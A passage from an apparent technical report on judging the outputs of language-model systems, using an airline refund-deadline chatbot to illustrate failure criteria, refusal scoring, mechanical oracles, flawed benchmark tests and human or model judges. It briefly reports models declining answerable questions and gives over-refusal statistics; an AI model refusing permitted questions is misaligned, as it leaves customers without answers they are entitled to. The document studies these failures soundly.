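When the analyst can't list the acceptable set, she can describe it by the properties that its members share. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, recommend starting from the goal of a test, breaking it into specific properties, and choosing an oracle for each. For a dependability analysis, a failure criterion also has to say which properties matter enough to make an output a failure. It can be written in six steps:

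1. State the function, including whom the system serves and in what circumstances.
2. Split the function into properties that a judge can check separately. For text, these usually include being true, complete, relevant, safe and in the required form.
3. Decide which properties are mandatory.
4. Set a threshold for any property that comes in degrees.
5. Grade the severity of each kind of failure.
6. Fix all of this in writing before anyone sees the outputs.

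For the customer who asks how long she has to claim a refund, the function might be "to tell the customer the deadline that applies to her ticket under the policy in force that day". The airline could grade severity from 1 to 4. A failure of severity 1 is a nuisance, 2 means that the customer has to ask again, 3 means that she or the airline could lose money, and 4 means serious harm beyond the refund itself. The rest of the criterion fits in a table:

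| Property | Requirement | Mandatory? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Every statement about deadlines, amounts and eligibility agrees with the policy | Yes | 3 |
| Complete | The reply gives the deadline and any condition that affects this customer | Yes | 2, or 3 if the omission could cost her the refund |
| Relevant | The reply answers her question and not a different one | Yes | 2 |
| Safe | The reply discloses nothing about other customers | Yes | 4 |
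| In the required form | The reply is polite and has at most 120 words | No | 1 |

A reply fails if it breaks any mandatory requirement. "You have 30 days" passes if no special condition applies to her. "You have 70 days" fails with severity 3, and "Please claim as soon as you can" fails with severity 2 because it omits the deadline. A correct reply of 400 words passes, but the analyst records its length as a defect of form.

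Thresholds may also have to cover repeated runs, because the same request can produce different replies. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that a strict requirement, such as a specified data format, should hold in every run, while a softer one, such as politeness, might need to hold only in most runs. By that standard, the airline would require the deadline to be correct in every run.

The sixth step is easy to neglect. Suppose 20 replies in 1,000 give a false deadline and another 40 give the right deadline without a link to the claim form. The failure rate is 2% if the link is optional and 6% if it is mandatory. Either rule is reasonable, but an analyst who chooses after seeing the replies can pick the rate she prefers, perhaps without noticing. If a reply turns up that no one foresaw, like the cabin upgrade, the airline has to amend the criterion and should apply the new version to all the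 replies, including those it has already judged. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends giving the criterion its own version number, separate from the model's, because a change in the criterion can alter the measured reliability of a service that hasn't changed.

Zhao also considers a support desk that handles billing disputes, where the unit to be judged is a whole conversation. The criterion must specify where a conversation starts and ends, whether handing the customer to a human is acceptable, and how to classify a conversation that the customer abandons. Zhao treats it as an open research question whether anyone can write such a criterion precisely enough for independent assessors to interpret outcomes in the same way. The airline can at least test its own criterion by having two people use it to judge the same trial replies and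 comparing their verdicts.

### Placing the awkward outputs

Refusals, unfinished sentences and half-right answers don't fit easily into "correct" and "wrong". The 2004 taxonomy helps because Avižienis and colleagues also classify how a service can fail. They distinguish *content failures*, in which the information is wrong, from *timing failures*, in which it arrives too early or too late. The false promise of 70 days is a content failure. A correct reply that arrives after the customer has closed the chat is a timing failure. If no reply comes, the failure is a *silence*, and if the model repeats one phrase endlessly, it is probably best described as *erratic*.

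*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the distinction between timing and content failures to the requests that a language model sends to other software. One kind of failure can lead to the other. If an airline's policy server doesn't respond and the model makes up a deadline, the server's timing failure leads to a content failure for the customer.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate *signalled* failures, which the system detects and reports with a warning, from *unsignalled* ones. A truncated reply is an unsignalled failure unless the desk's software detects the cut and adds a warning, even if the customer can spot the problem herself. She can see that a reply ending at "You have 30 days to claim if you" is incomplete. But suppose the full reply was "You have 30 days to claim. For tickets bought with points, the limit is 14 days", and the software cut it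 off after the first sentence. A customer who paid with points would not see that anything was missing.

A warning has to be specific to be of much use. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a system can be wrong and still flag its output properly, and that a useful warning tells people what to do about the problem. "I could not confirm this deadline, so please check the refunds page before relying on it" meets that standard. A general notice that AI can make mistakes falls short when it is placed under every reply, because it also appears under the correct ones.

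Severity needs its own grade, because the severity of a bad reply depends on more than whether anyone can detect the failure. A spelling mistake is trivial even if nobody notices it, while a refusal can be harmful even though the customer sees it immediately, for example if their claim expires that night. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in the infrastructure that runs language models, omits severity on the grounds that it depends almost entirely on detectability, which may be true for servers.

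Partly correct replies resemble what Avižienis and colleagues call a *partial failure*, which leaves the user with some of the service she needs. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for something like a biography. Under the strict rule, longer replies are more likely to fail. If each statement independently has a 98% chance of being true, a one-statement reply fails 2% of the time and a ten-statement reply about 18% of the time. The airline can reasonably keep the strict rule for deadlines and amounts, where one false statement can cost money, and allow small errors elsewhere.

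### Is a refusal a failure?

Researchers score "I don't know" in different ways. In the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead counts an abstention as correct when the model lacked the evidence to answer. One of its tests has 100 questions with no supporting evidence, so a model that refused every question would score 100% on that test but zero on the nine benchmarks.

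If an airline's policy doesn't cover a customer's case, "I don't know, but a colleague will reply today" may be the best reply its support desk can give, and the airline should include it in the set of acceptable outputs. If the policy does cover her case, a desk that gives the same reply fails to provide a service it could have provided. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports both appropriate and unnecessary abstentions in one experiment. Its combined method for making models abstain was 96 to 98% accurate on 50 test items, but two of the three models still declined to answer 10% of the answerable ones.

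The failure rate can depend heavily on whether handovers count as failures. Suppose the desk answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and passes 60 to a human. The failure rate is 4% if every handover is acceptable and 10% if none is. If the policy contained the answer to 45 of the 60, and the airline counts only those handovers as failures, the rate is 8.5%. Zhao cites a study of older language models by Zhou and colleagues. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

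Kalai and colleagues propose stating that cost in the test itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the instructions announce. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring corresponds to t = 0, under which any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. They consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm in a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and its users. An airline has one application and knows roughly what a wrong deadline costs, so it is better placed to choose t.

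Developers can also make a system refuse whenever a risk score exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off lets through fewer bad answers but, as Dobriban observes, makes the system less useful. He describes a way to limit the refusals. If the airline has risk scores for 999 past requests and sets the cut-off at the 50th highest, a new request of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee covers only how often the system refuses, and how often its answers are wrong depends on how well the risk score identifies bad replies.

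### Pass or fail, or a score

A graded score keeps information that a pass-or-fail verdict discards, such as the difference between a clumsy reply and a dangerous one. But counting failures from scores requires a threshold. Dobslaw and colleagues reviewed three widely used testing tools and found that testers often use one to convert a continuous score, such as similarity to a good answer on a scale from 0 to 1, into pass or fail. If 30 of the airline's 1,000 replies score below 0.5 and 90 score below 0.7, its failure rate is 3% or 9% depending on the threshold, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer either one.

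Averages have a different weakness, since good properties can make up for bad ones. If the five properties in the airline's criterion carry equal weight, a polite, concise reply with a false deadline scores 80%, the same as a true reply that is merely too long. Something like this may happen in WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks with a graded scale. Kalai and colleagues note that its rubric might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Checking the mandatory properties first and scoring only the replies that pass avoids the problem.

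The line between correct and incorrect outputs is easier to defend if it is based on the consequences of failure. Avižienis and colleagues set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of failure severity, and the levels depend on the application. Zhao's billing desk example requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a failure of severity 3 or higher, such as materially wrong guidance or a false report that the dispute is resolved. Zhao offers the 2.5% only as an illustration.

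The airline could also report the count at every level. If the worst defect is of severity 4 in 1 of its 1,000 replies, severity 3 in 24, severity 2 in 30 and severity 1 in 90, then 2.5% of replies fail when the line is drawn at severity 3, 5.5% when it is drawn at 2, and 14.5% when every defect counts. An airline that draws the line at 3 has to argue that asking again is only a small inconvenience to its customers, and a reader who doubts that can use the 5.5% instead.

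## Oracles that compute a verdict: reference answers, tests and consistency checks

Two people could apply the failure criterion to 1,000 replies in a few days, but a tester who has to judge hundreds of thousands of outputs needs a program. A program is cheap to run and usually gives the same verdict on the same output. But it can check only what someone has expressed as a comparison or a calculation, and its verdicts may not match the failure criterion.

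### Where a verdict gets its authority

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle for software or acts as one. It classifies each oracle by the source of its authority, meaning what a tester would point to if someone challenged the verdict. This source is separate from the oracle's form and from the procedure that produces the verdict. For example, two identical tests could contain the line "deadline = 30 days" because one tester copied the number from the refund policy and the other accepted a language model's guess. Only the first tester could cite a document to defend the verdict.

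| Source of authority | What the airline could point to | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written refund policy | 35 |
| Current implementation | What the refund program, or its existing tests, do now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| A person | A manager's decision on this reply | 7 |
| A separate implementation | A second refund program | 5 |
| An earlier version | Last year's refund program | 2 |
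| Implicit signs | A crash or a malformed output | 0 |

These are primary sources only. Four of the studies also use crashes and malformed outputs as a secondary signal, which is useful to any tester because testers can interpret a crash without a policy.

In 38 of the 83 studies, researchers report oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, while researchers in only 11 mention over-strict oracles that reject correct behaviour. Mughal and Bilal warn that these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs. The counts also come from software testing, since the review excludes studies that test the language model itself. Checkers of short written answers tend to make the opposite error and reject correct answers.

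### Exact match and its relatives

The simplest mechanical oracle compares an output with a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. It works well when the acceptable set contains only one short string, such as the name of a queue. With a larger set, it rejects correct answers that are written differently from the reference. If the reference answer is "30 days", exact match rejects both "thirty days" and "You have 30 days".

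Rule-based checkers can recognise some equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on checker errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers they accept are correct. However, they accept only 86 to 93% of the correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the checkers had rejected these mostly because of their language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) identifies the same three causes.

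*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even worse figure. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% on average, and it did worst on lists and strings of text. Because the reference is another model's judgments, this figure doesn't give the checker's exact error rate.

Wrong acceptances also occur, but less often. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect. An airline could tolerate this error in refunds recorded in cents, but not in booking numbers.

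A checker's settings can matter as much as its method. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers, so a failure criterion that relies on a checker should include the checker's configuration.

The program has to find the answer in the output before it can compare it with the reference. Testers often use a *regular expression*, a search pattern such as "the word after 'Label:'". The choice of rule can largely determine the result. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one model scores 0.3% when the whole output must match the reference and 80.0% when only the beginning must match. But the looser rule can accept wrong answers. If the reference is "14 days", a reply that begins "14 days was the old limit, and you now have 30" would pass.

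### Why parsing failures need their own count

A language model used as a classifier may write something that matches none of the labels, whereas a conventional classifier always outputs one of them. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested two commercial models on sorting 5,000 Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. With the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returned an unparseable label on 15.1% of posts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on none.

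Huynh and Pham scored these outputs as incorrect, which they call the conservative choice, but they recommend reporting the parse rate separately because a single score mixes two defects. GPT-5.6 Luna was competitive at detecting anxiety, scoring 0.806 against 0.846 for Claude Sonnet 5, but its average over the four categories was the lowest of the six systems they tested.

They attribute the unparseable labels to a general weakness in following instructions, because the rate hardly changed (14.9%) after they deleted words such as "anxiety" from the posts. Refusals would explain that result about as well, since a post can still be about distress without the word. Formatting problems and refusals need different fixes, which is another reason to look at these outputs separately.

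The rule for counting them can change the failure rate several times over. Suppose the airline replaces its classifier with a language model, which labels 800 of 1,000 messages correctly and 50 wrongly, and writes something unparseable for the other 150. Three published rules give three failure rates:

| Rule for unparseable outputs | Precedent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | Huynh and Pham | 200/1,000 = 20% |
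| Exclude them from scoring | *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | 50/850 = 5.9% |
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | *ScopeBench* | 50/1,000 = 5% |

Excluding unparseable outputs did little harm in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), where the researchers could extract an answer from 99.9% of the outputs. But it can badly distort scores when few outputs are parseable. In one test described in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, only two of a model's 1,000 outputs were parseable and both were correct, so the official scoring rule gave the model a perfect score. In *ScopeBench* (2026), 17 of the 21 models had no unparseable outputs. The researchers sent the prompts again to three of the other four, and none of the new responses was parseable.

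Parsing failures can also make a model's ability appear to change. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, found that some models seemed to answer science questions better under compression. For GPT-4o, however, the share of outputs that the extractor could read also rose by 16.8 percentage points. Parsing failure rates also differ widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a regular expression failed to extract an answer from 66 to 99% of one small model's outputs, depending on the benchmark, but rarely failed on outputs from several larger models.

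Whether an unparseable output is a failure depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If the airline's own software reads the label and cannot route the message, the desk has failed. But the oracle has failed if only the tester's script needs the label in that form and a human agent would have understood the output.

### Scores based on shared words

For longer text, the most common mechanical oracles measure how many words an output shares with a reference. The simplest is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, is a family of such measures. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

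BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, looks at unbroken sequences of one to four words. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ),

where pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, and each weight wₙ is normally 1/4. The brevity penalty BP lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference.

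Suppose the reference is "You have 30 days to claim a refund", and the airline scores two replies against it:

| Reply | Correct? | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please request your money back within 30 days | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| You have 70 days to claim a refund | No | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.59 |

All three sentences have eight words. The correct reply shares only "30" and "days" with the reference, so P, R and F1 are all 2/8. It shares no three-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. The false reply shares seven words with the reference, in the same order. Its pₙ values are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, with a geometric mean of 0.59. No threshold on any of these scores passes the correct reply and fails the false one.

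The example is a deliberately hard case, and adding references with other wordings would raise the correct reply's score. The false reply would still score well, because overlap measures give the one word that matters no more weight than any other. *WILSON* (2026), which uses these measures for written diagnoses, describes BLEU as an index of "lexical mimicry rather than diagnostic correctness".

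BLEU was also designed for a different purpose. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), its creators compared it with human judgement at the level of whole translation systems. An average over thousands of sentences may show which of two systems is better without giving a reliable verdict on any one sentence, and a dependability analysis needs those individual verdicts. Even as averages, such scores have often failed to correlate strongly with human judgement. For the refund reply, a short program that looks for a number followed by "days" and compares it with the policy would judge both examples correctly.

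### Running generated code against tests

A tester judges a generated program by running it against a set of tests. Each test supplies an input and a condition on the result, for example that the refund on a 200-euro fare is 180 euros. A program that passes behaves correctly on the inputs tried but may still be wrong on others. A correct program may also fail because a test checks for a detail that was never requested.

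Much of the recent evidence on both problems comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives code and a description of a problem, and writes a change to the code, called a *patch*. The benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen. These tests come from the developers' original fix, so most of them confirm that one particular solution works.

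Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for wrong patches that had passed the existing tests. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never reached, then write plausible but wrong patches and further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

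In one task, a patch had to convert a password to a string before passing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

Their first set of stronger tests was also flawed, because in 53 of the 500 tasks it demanded details specific to the developers' fix. They had to revise or remove those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. Excluding those 53 tasks entirely still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total. Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were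 wrong, and another that found wrong but passing patches in 12.75% of the cases it examined.

Tests can be much better than this. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that the contest site LeetCode, which runs a fuller set of tests, rejected four (1.85%) of 216 patches that had passed tests from programming contests. Contest organisers write tests to defeat wrong solutions, which probably explains much of the difference.

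### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description never mentioned.

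For one task, the tests import the function "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. Another task describes only one of three problems that the developers had fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

The engineers audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little.

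Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, explain why it is harder to prove that a test is too strict than that it is too weak. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong, or may be correct and rejected by an over-strict test, and deciding which requires interpreting an informal description. They gave two language models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. Both models answered no for 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. Among tasks that human reviewers had already labelled, the two models together flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests.

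Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks and ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches that had failed the original ones. Of these patches, 61% passed. Some of those that passed may be wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Still, the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the original rejections were mistaken.

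Both kinds of mistake affect the same leaderboard, in opposite directions. Stronger tests lowered the scores of 30 leading systems by 14.56 points on average, and counting the patches that pass the looser tests would raise each leading system's score by 6.6 to 12 points. It would be unwise to add these figures together, because the researchers used different methods. But the published scores could be roughly right in total and still be wrong about many individual patches.

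*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that adding tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but may also cause correct programs to fail. When researchers added generated tests to 257 problems, fewer wrong programs passed on 120 of them, and fewer programs labelled correct passed on 134.

### Tests written by a language model

A developer can also ask a language model to write the tests, including the expected results. *Nexus* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined the incorrect tests that a small OpenAI model wrote from descriptions of functions. On each of seven benchmarks, about 80% or more of the mistakes were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. Choosing a valid input is apparently easier for the model than predicting the correct output.

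If the model is also given the code, its oracle may only record what the code does. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that model-written oracles mainly captured a program's actual behaviour, which makes faults hard to find.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the consequences. They injected faults into 145 past changes to three scientific software projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. They ran each test on the faulty version and on the sound one, which gives four outcomes:

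| Faulty code | Sound code | Kind of test | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 8–17% |
| Passes | Passes | Weak | Most of the rest, together with invalid tests |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | See above |

Charoosaei and colleagues deliberately selected hard faults by keeping only those that the projects' own tests had missed. Ordinary test generators would do worse, since they discard any test that fails on the current code, including the few that reveal a fault. A test that enforces a fault passes the faulty program, then fails the correct one after a developer repairs the fault.

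The airline would have this problem if it generated tests from a refund program with the wrong deadline, because the tests would check that customers get 70 days. Taking the expected values from the refund policy instead keeps the program's mistakes out of the tests.

### Comparing related outputs

Some oracles need no reference answer. A *metamorphic relation* states what should happen to the output when the tester changes the input in a known way. If the airline refunds 90% of every fare, doubling the fare should double the refund, so a program f that computes the refund for a fare x must satisfy f(2x) = 2f(x). The tester can check this for any fare without working out the refund by hand.

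The same approach works for text. Rewording a customer's question should not change the deadline in the reply, but changing "bought with cash" to "bought with points" should change it from 30 days to 14. If the reply to the reworded question gives a different deadline, at least one of the two replies is wrong, although the relation can't be used to tell which.

A metamorphic test passes any program whose errors preserve the relation it checks. For example, a program that wrongly refunds 80% of every fare still satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x). Mughal and Bilal describe a function that recognises leap years. Leap years repeat every 400 years, so a tester might check that the function gives the same answer for 1900 and 2300. If the programmer forgot that most century years are not leap years, the function would wrongly classify both as leap years and still pass the test.

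False alarms arise when the relation doesn't hold. If the airline deducts a fixed fee of 25 euros, the correct refund is 175 euros on a 200-euro fare and 375 euros on a 400-euro fare, so a correct program fails the doubling test. The altered images that Dunn and colleagues used on classifiers carried the same risk, because the old label did not always fit the new image.

### Agreement among several implementations

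*Differential testing* means running several programs that should give the same result and investigating any differences. A second refund program, written by another team from the same policy, would give a different result from the first wherever only one of them has a fault. When testing generated code, a tester can have a language model write as many versions as she likes, but Mughal and Bilal caution that such versions are less independent of one another than programs by separate developers.

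*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers have treated as a valid oracle: a language model's own statement of the expected output, the output of a single program that a contest site has accepted as correct, and agreement among all the accepted programs available.

Liang and colleagues had two small language models predict outputs for 114 contest tasks, using only inputs on which three accepted programs agreed. The models' predictions matched the programs' answer only 27.79% and 50.12% of the time.

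A single accepted program was also a misleading oracle. Liang and colleagues used one to evaluate a method that mutates a model's test inputs to expose more faulty programs. The mutated tests appeared to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more of the faulty programs than the originals when judged by that program's answers alone. When the researchers checked the same tests with the other accepted programs, the change was between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Many mutated inputs broke the task's rules, so programs were free to respond differently, and the evaluation had counted these harmless differences as faults. Adding one more accepted program was enough to remove most of the false gain.

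To check whether disagreement among accepted programs proves that a test is bad, two doctoral students independently reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without seeing how any program had behaved. With the sample weighted to represent all the disputed inputs, both reviewers judged 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid. Both judged 18 of the 300 valid, and for 13 of those their own answers supported the original program against the dissenters. Discarding every disputed test would therefore lose a few valid ones.

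The review covers only disputed inputs, so it can't show how often accepted programs agree on a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may share defects, which agreement doesn't protect against. Suppose each of three refund programs is wrong on 5% of requests, independently of the others. All three would be wrong together on 0.0125% of requests, and even then their answers would often differ. But if the written policy omits a rule that applies to 2% of requests, all three teams will probably make the same mistake on those. That shared mistake would be 160 times as common as three independent errors on the same request, and comparing the programs' answers wouldn't detect it.

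### Agreement among repeated samples

The simplest version of this check needs only one model. The tester sends it the same request several times and compares the answers, taking the most frequent as the expected one. If the model gives a deadline of 30 days in six replies and 14 days in four, at least some of the replies are wrong, unless the policy allows both.

Repeated samples have even more in common than programs written by different teams, because they come from the same weights, training data and prompt. Agreement among them therefore rules out only mistakes that vary from run to run. In the example of the flipped bit in the airline's stored policy, all ten replies would repeat the altered figure of 70 days.

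The consistency check also raises false alarms when several answers are acceptable. Ten good replies to a complaint may all differ, so the tester has to compare a specific fact from each reply or group the replies by meaning before comparing them.

### Matching oracles to tasks

Mughal and Bilal advise choosing a source of authority based on what the project already has. Documentation supports specification-based tests, and a trusted second program allows a comparison. For interactive or visual software, researchers often have only the model's own knowledge. Mughal and Bilal consider this the least grounded option and would combine it with human review.

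The airline can measure any oracle's error rates by testing it on replies already known to be correct or incorrect. It could take 200 replies that a manager has approved and make a copy of each with a false deadline. If the oracle fails 16 of the approved replies and passes 4 of the altered ones, it raises false alarms on 8% of correct replies and misses 2% of incorrect ones, at least when the mistake is a false deadline. Only 13 of the 83 reviewed studies checked their oracles this way, by deliberately introducing faults, while 52 compared them with oracles already known to be good.

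The table below lists the tasks in the same order as before, from least to most open to dispute. In the lower rows, a mechanical check covers only part of the criterion, and a person or a model judge has to decide the rest.

| Task | Mechanical oracle to start with | Bad outputs it may pass | Good outputs it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Exact match on the extracted option, with a separate count of unparseable outputs | An option that the output mentions but doesn't choose | A correct choice in an unexpected format |
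| Numerical answer | Comparison with a reference, within a stated tolerance | A near miss inside the tolerance | The right value in other units or notation |
| Code | Tests written from the specification, and a second implementation if there is one | Programs that fail only on untried inputs | Working programs that differ in an unspecified detail |
| Translation | Comparison of names, numbers and dates with the original | A reversed meaning with the right numbers | A date in another valid format |
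| Summary | Comparison of the figures in the summary with the source | A summary that omits the main point | Figures that the summary has sensibly rounded |
| Open advice | Metamorphic checks, such as changing an irrelevant detail of the request | Advice that is consistently bad | Advice that varies between equally good options |
| Image or video | A classifier that looks for the requested objects | The right objects in an absurd arrangement | An object in a style that the classifier doesn't recognise |

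## People and language models as judges of generated output

A program can check that a reply gives the refund deadline as 30 days, but not that the reply answers the question the customer meant to ask. For that, the airline needs a person or a *model judge*, a language model that judges another model's output. People and model judges both make mistakes and disagree with one another, so the airline has to decide whose verdict to use and how far to trust it.

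### Who has authority over the verdict

The possible judges have different information:

| Judge | Best placed to judge | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the request | Whether the reply answers what she meant to ask | Whether it is true |
| Ordinary users | Whether it is clear and usable | The facts, the policy and what this customer wanted |
| Trained raters | Whether it meets the written criterion | Anything the criterion leaves out |
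| Domain experts | Whether its facts are right | The customer's intent and the company's rules |
| The operator (here, the airline) | Whether it follows company policy | The customer's intent |
| A model judge | Whether it agrees with the documents in the judge's prompt | Anything found in neither the prompt nor the training data |

Many apparent conflicts between judges disappear once the airline identifies which property each verdict concerns. Suppose a customer is happy with a reply that promises her 70 days, but the refunds manager rejects it. The reply fails because the customer can judge its relevance but not whether the deadline is correct. If the manager approves an accurate reply about refunds but the customer says she wanted a later flight, her verdict on relevance stands, at least if her message was clear. The failure criterion can therefore name who decides each property, such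 as the refunds manager for truth and completeness, the customer for relevance, and trained raters for form.

The operator's authority has limits. Air Canada wrote its own fare rules but did not have the final say on its chatbot's reply to Jake Moffatt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recounts how a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

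Conflicts are harder to settle when two people with the same information judge the same property. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge 19,000 answers to medical questions from five language models. The physicians saw a reference answer and marked each model's answer "correct" or "incorrect", or "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to decide. Two physicians judged each of 18,000 answers, and their verdicts produced no majority for 2,770 of them (15%). A further physician settled 2,537 of these. The researchers excluded the 374 of the 19,000 answers (2%) that still had no consensus. In a failure count, these would be undecided outputs, and the analyst should report how many there are.

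Mughal and Bilal describe "LLM as a judge" as a way of producing a verdict, not a reason to trust it. Of the 22 studies in their review that used a model judge, the verdict rested mainly on a specification in 8, on criteria from a person in 3, and on the model's own knowledge in 9.

### What people check and what they miss

Counting customers' complaints as failures is convenient because customers see every reply, but it works only if they notice when a reply is wrong.

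*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its output, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as search results. Some of those who don't check said they trust the model, and others said checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

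These answers are self-reported, and some people probably overstate how careful they are. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may skip the check when the only mistakes are hard to spot. "You have 70 days" looks as plausible as "You have 30 days", so a customer who relies on suspicion would probably miss the mistake.

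*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people checked details that a model had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong. To check them, each participant had either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model. Participants with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but participants who read them accepted more answers and were less likely to detect the wrong ones. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, so the result applies to one-sided explanations. An airline that employs raters should still give them the relevant passage of the policy rather than a model's account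 of why the reply is right.

In their review of similar experiments, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that a reply may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Most studies measure only reliance. Source citations and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail seems to work better, although few studies have tried it.

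User satisfaction is not a reliable measure of correctness either. In one experiment in the review, people were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Complaints can understate failures considerably. If 40 of the airline's 1,000 replies are wrong, and customers notice a quarter of these 40 and complain about half of those 10, the airline receives five complaints.

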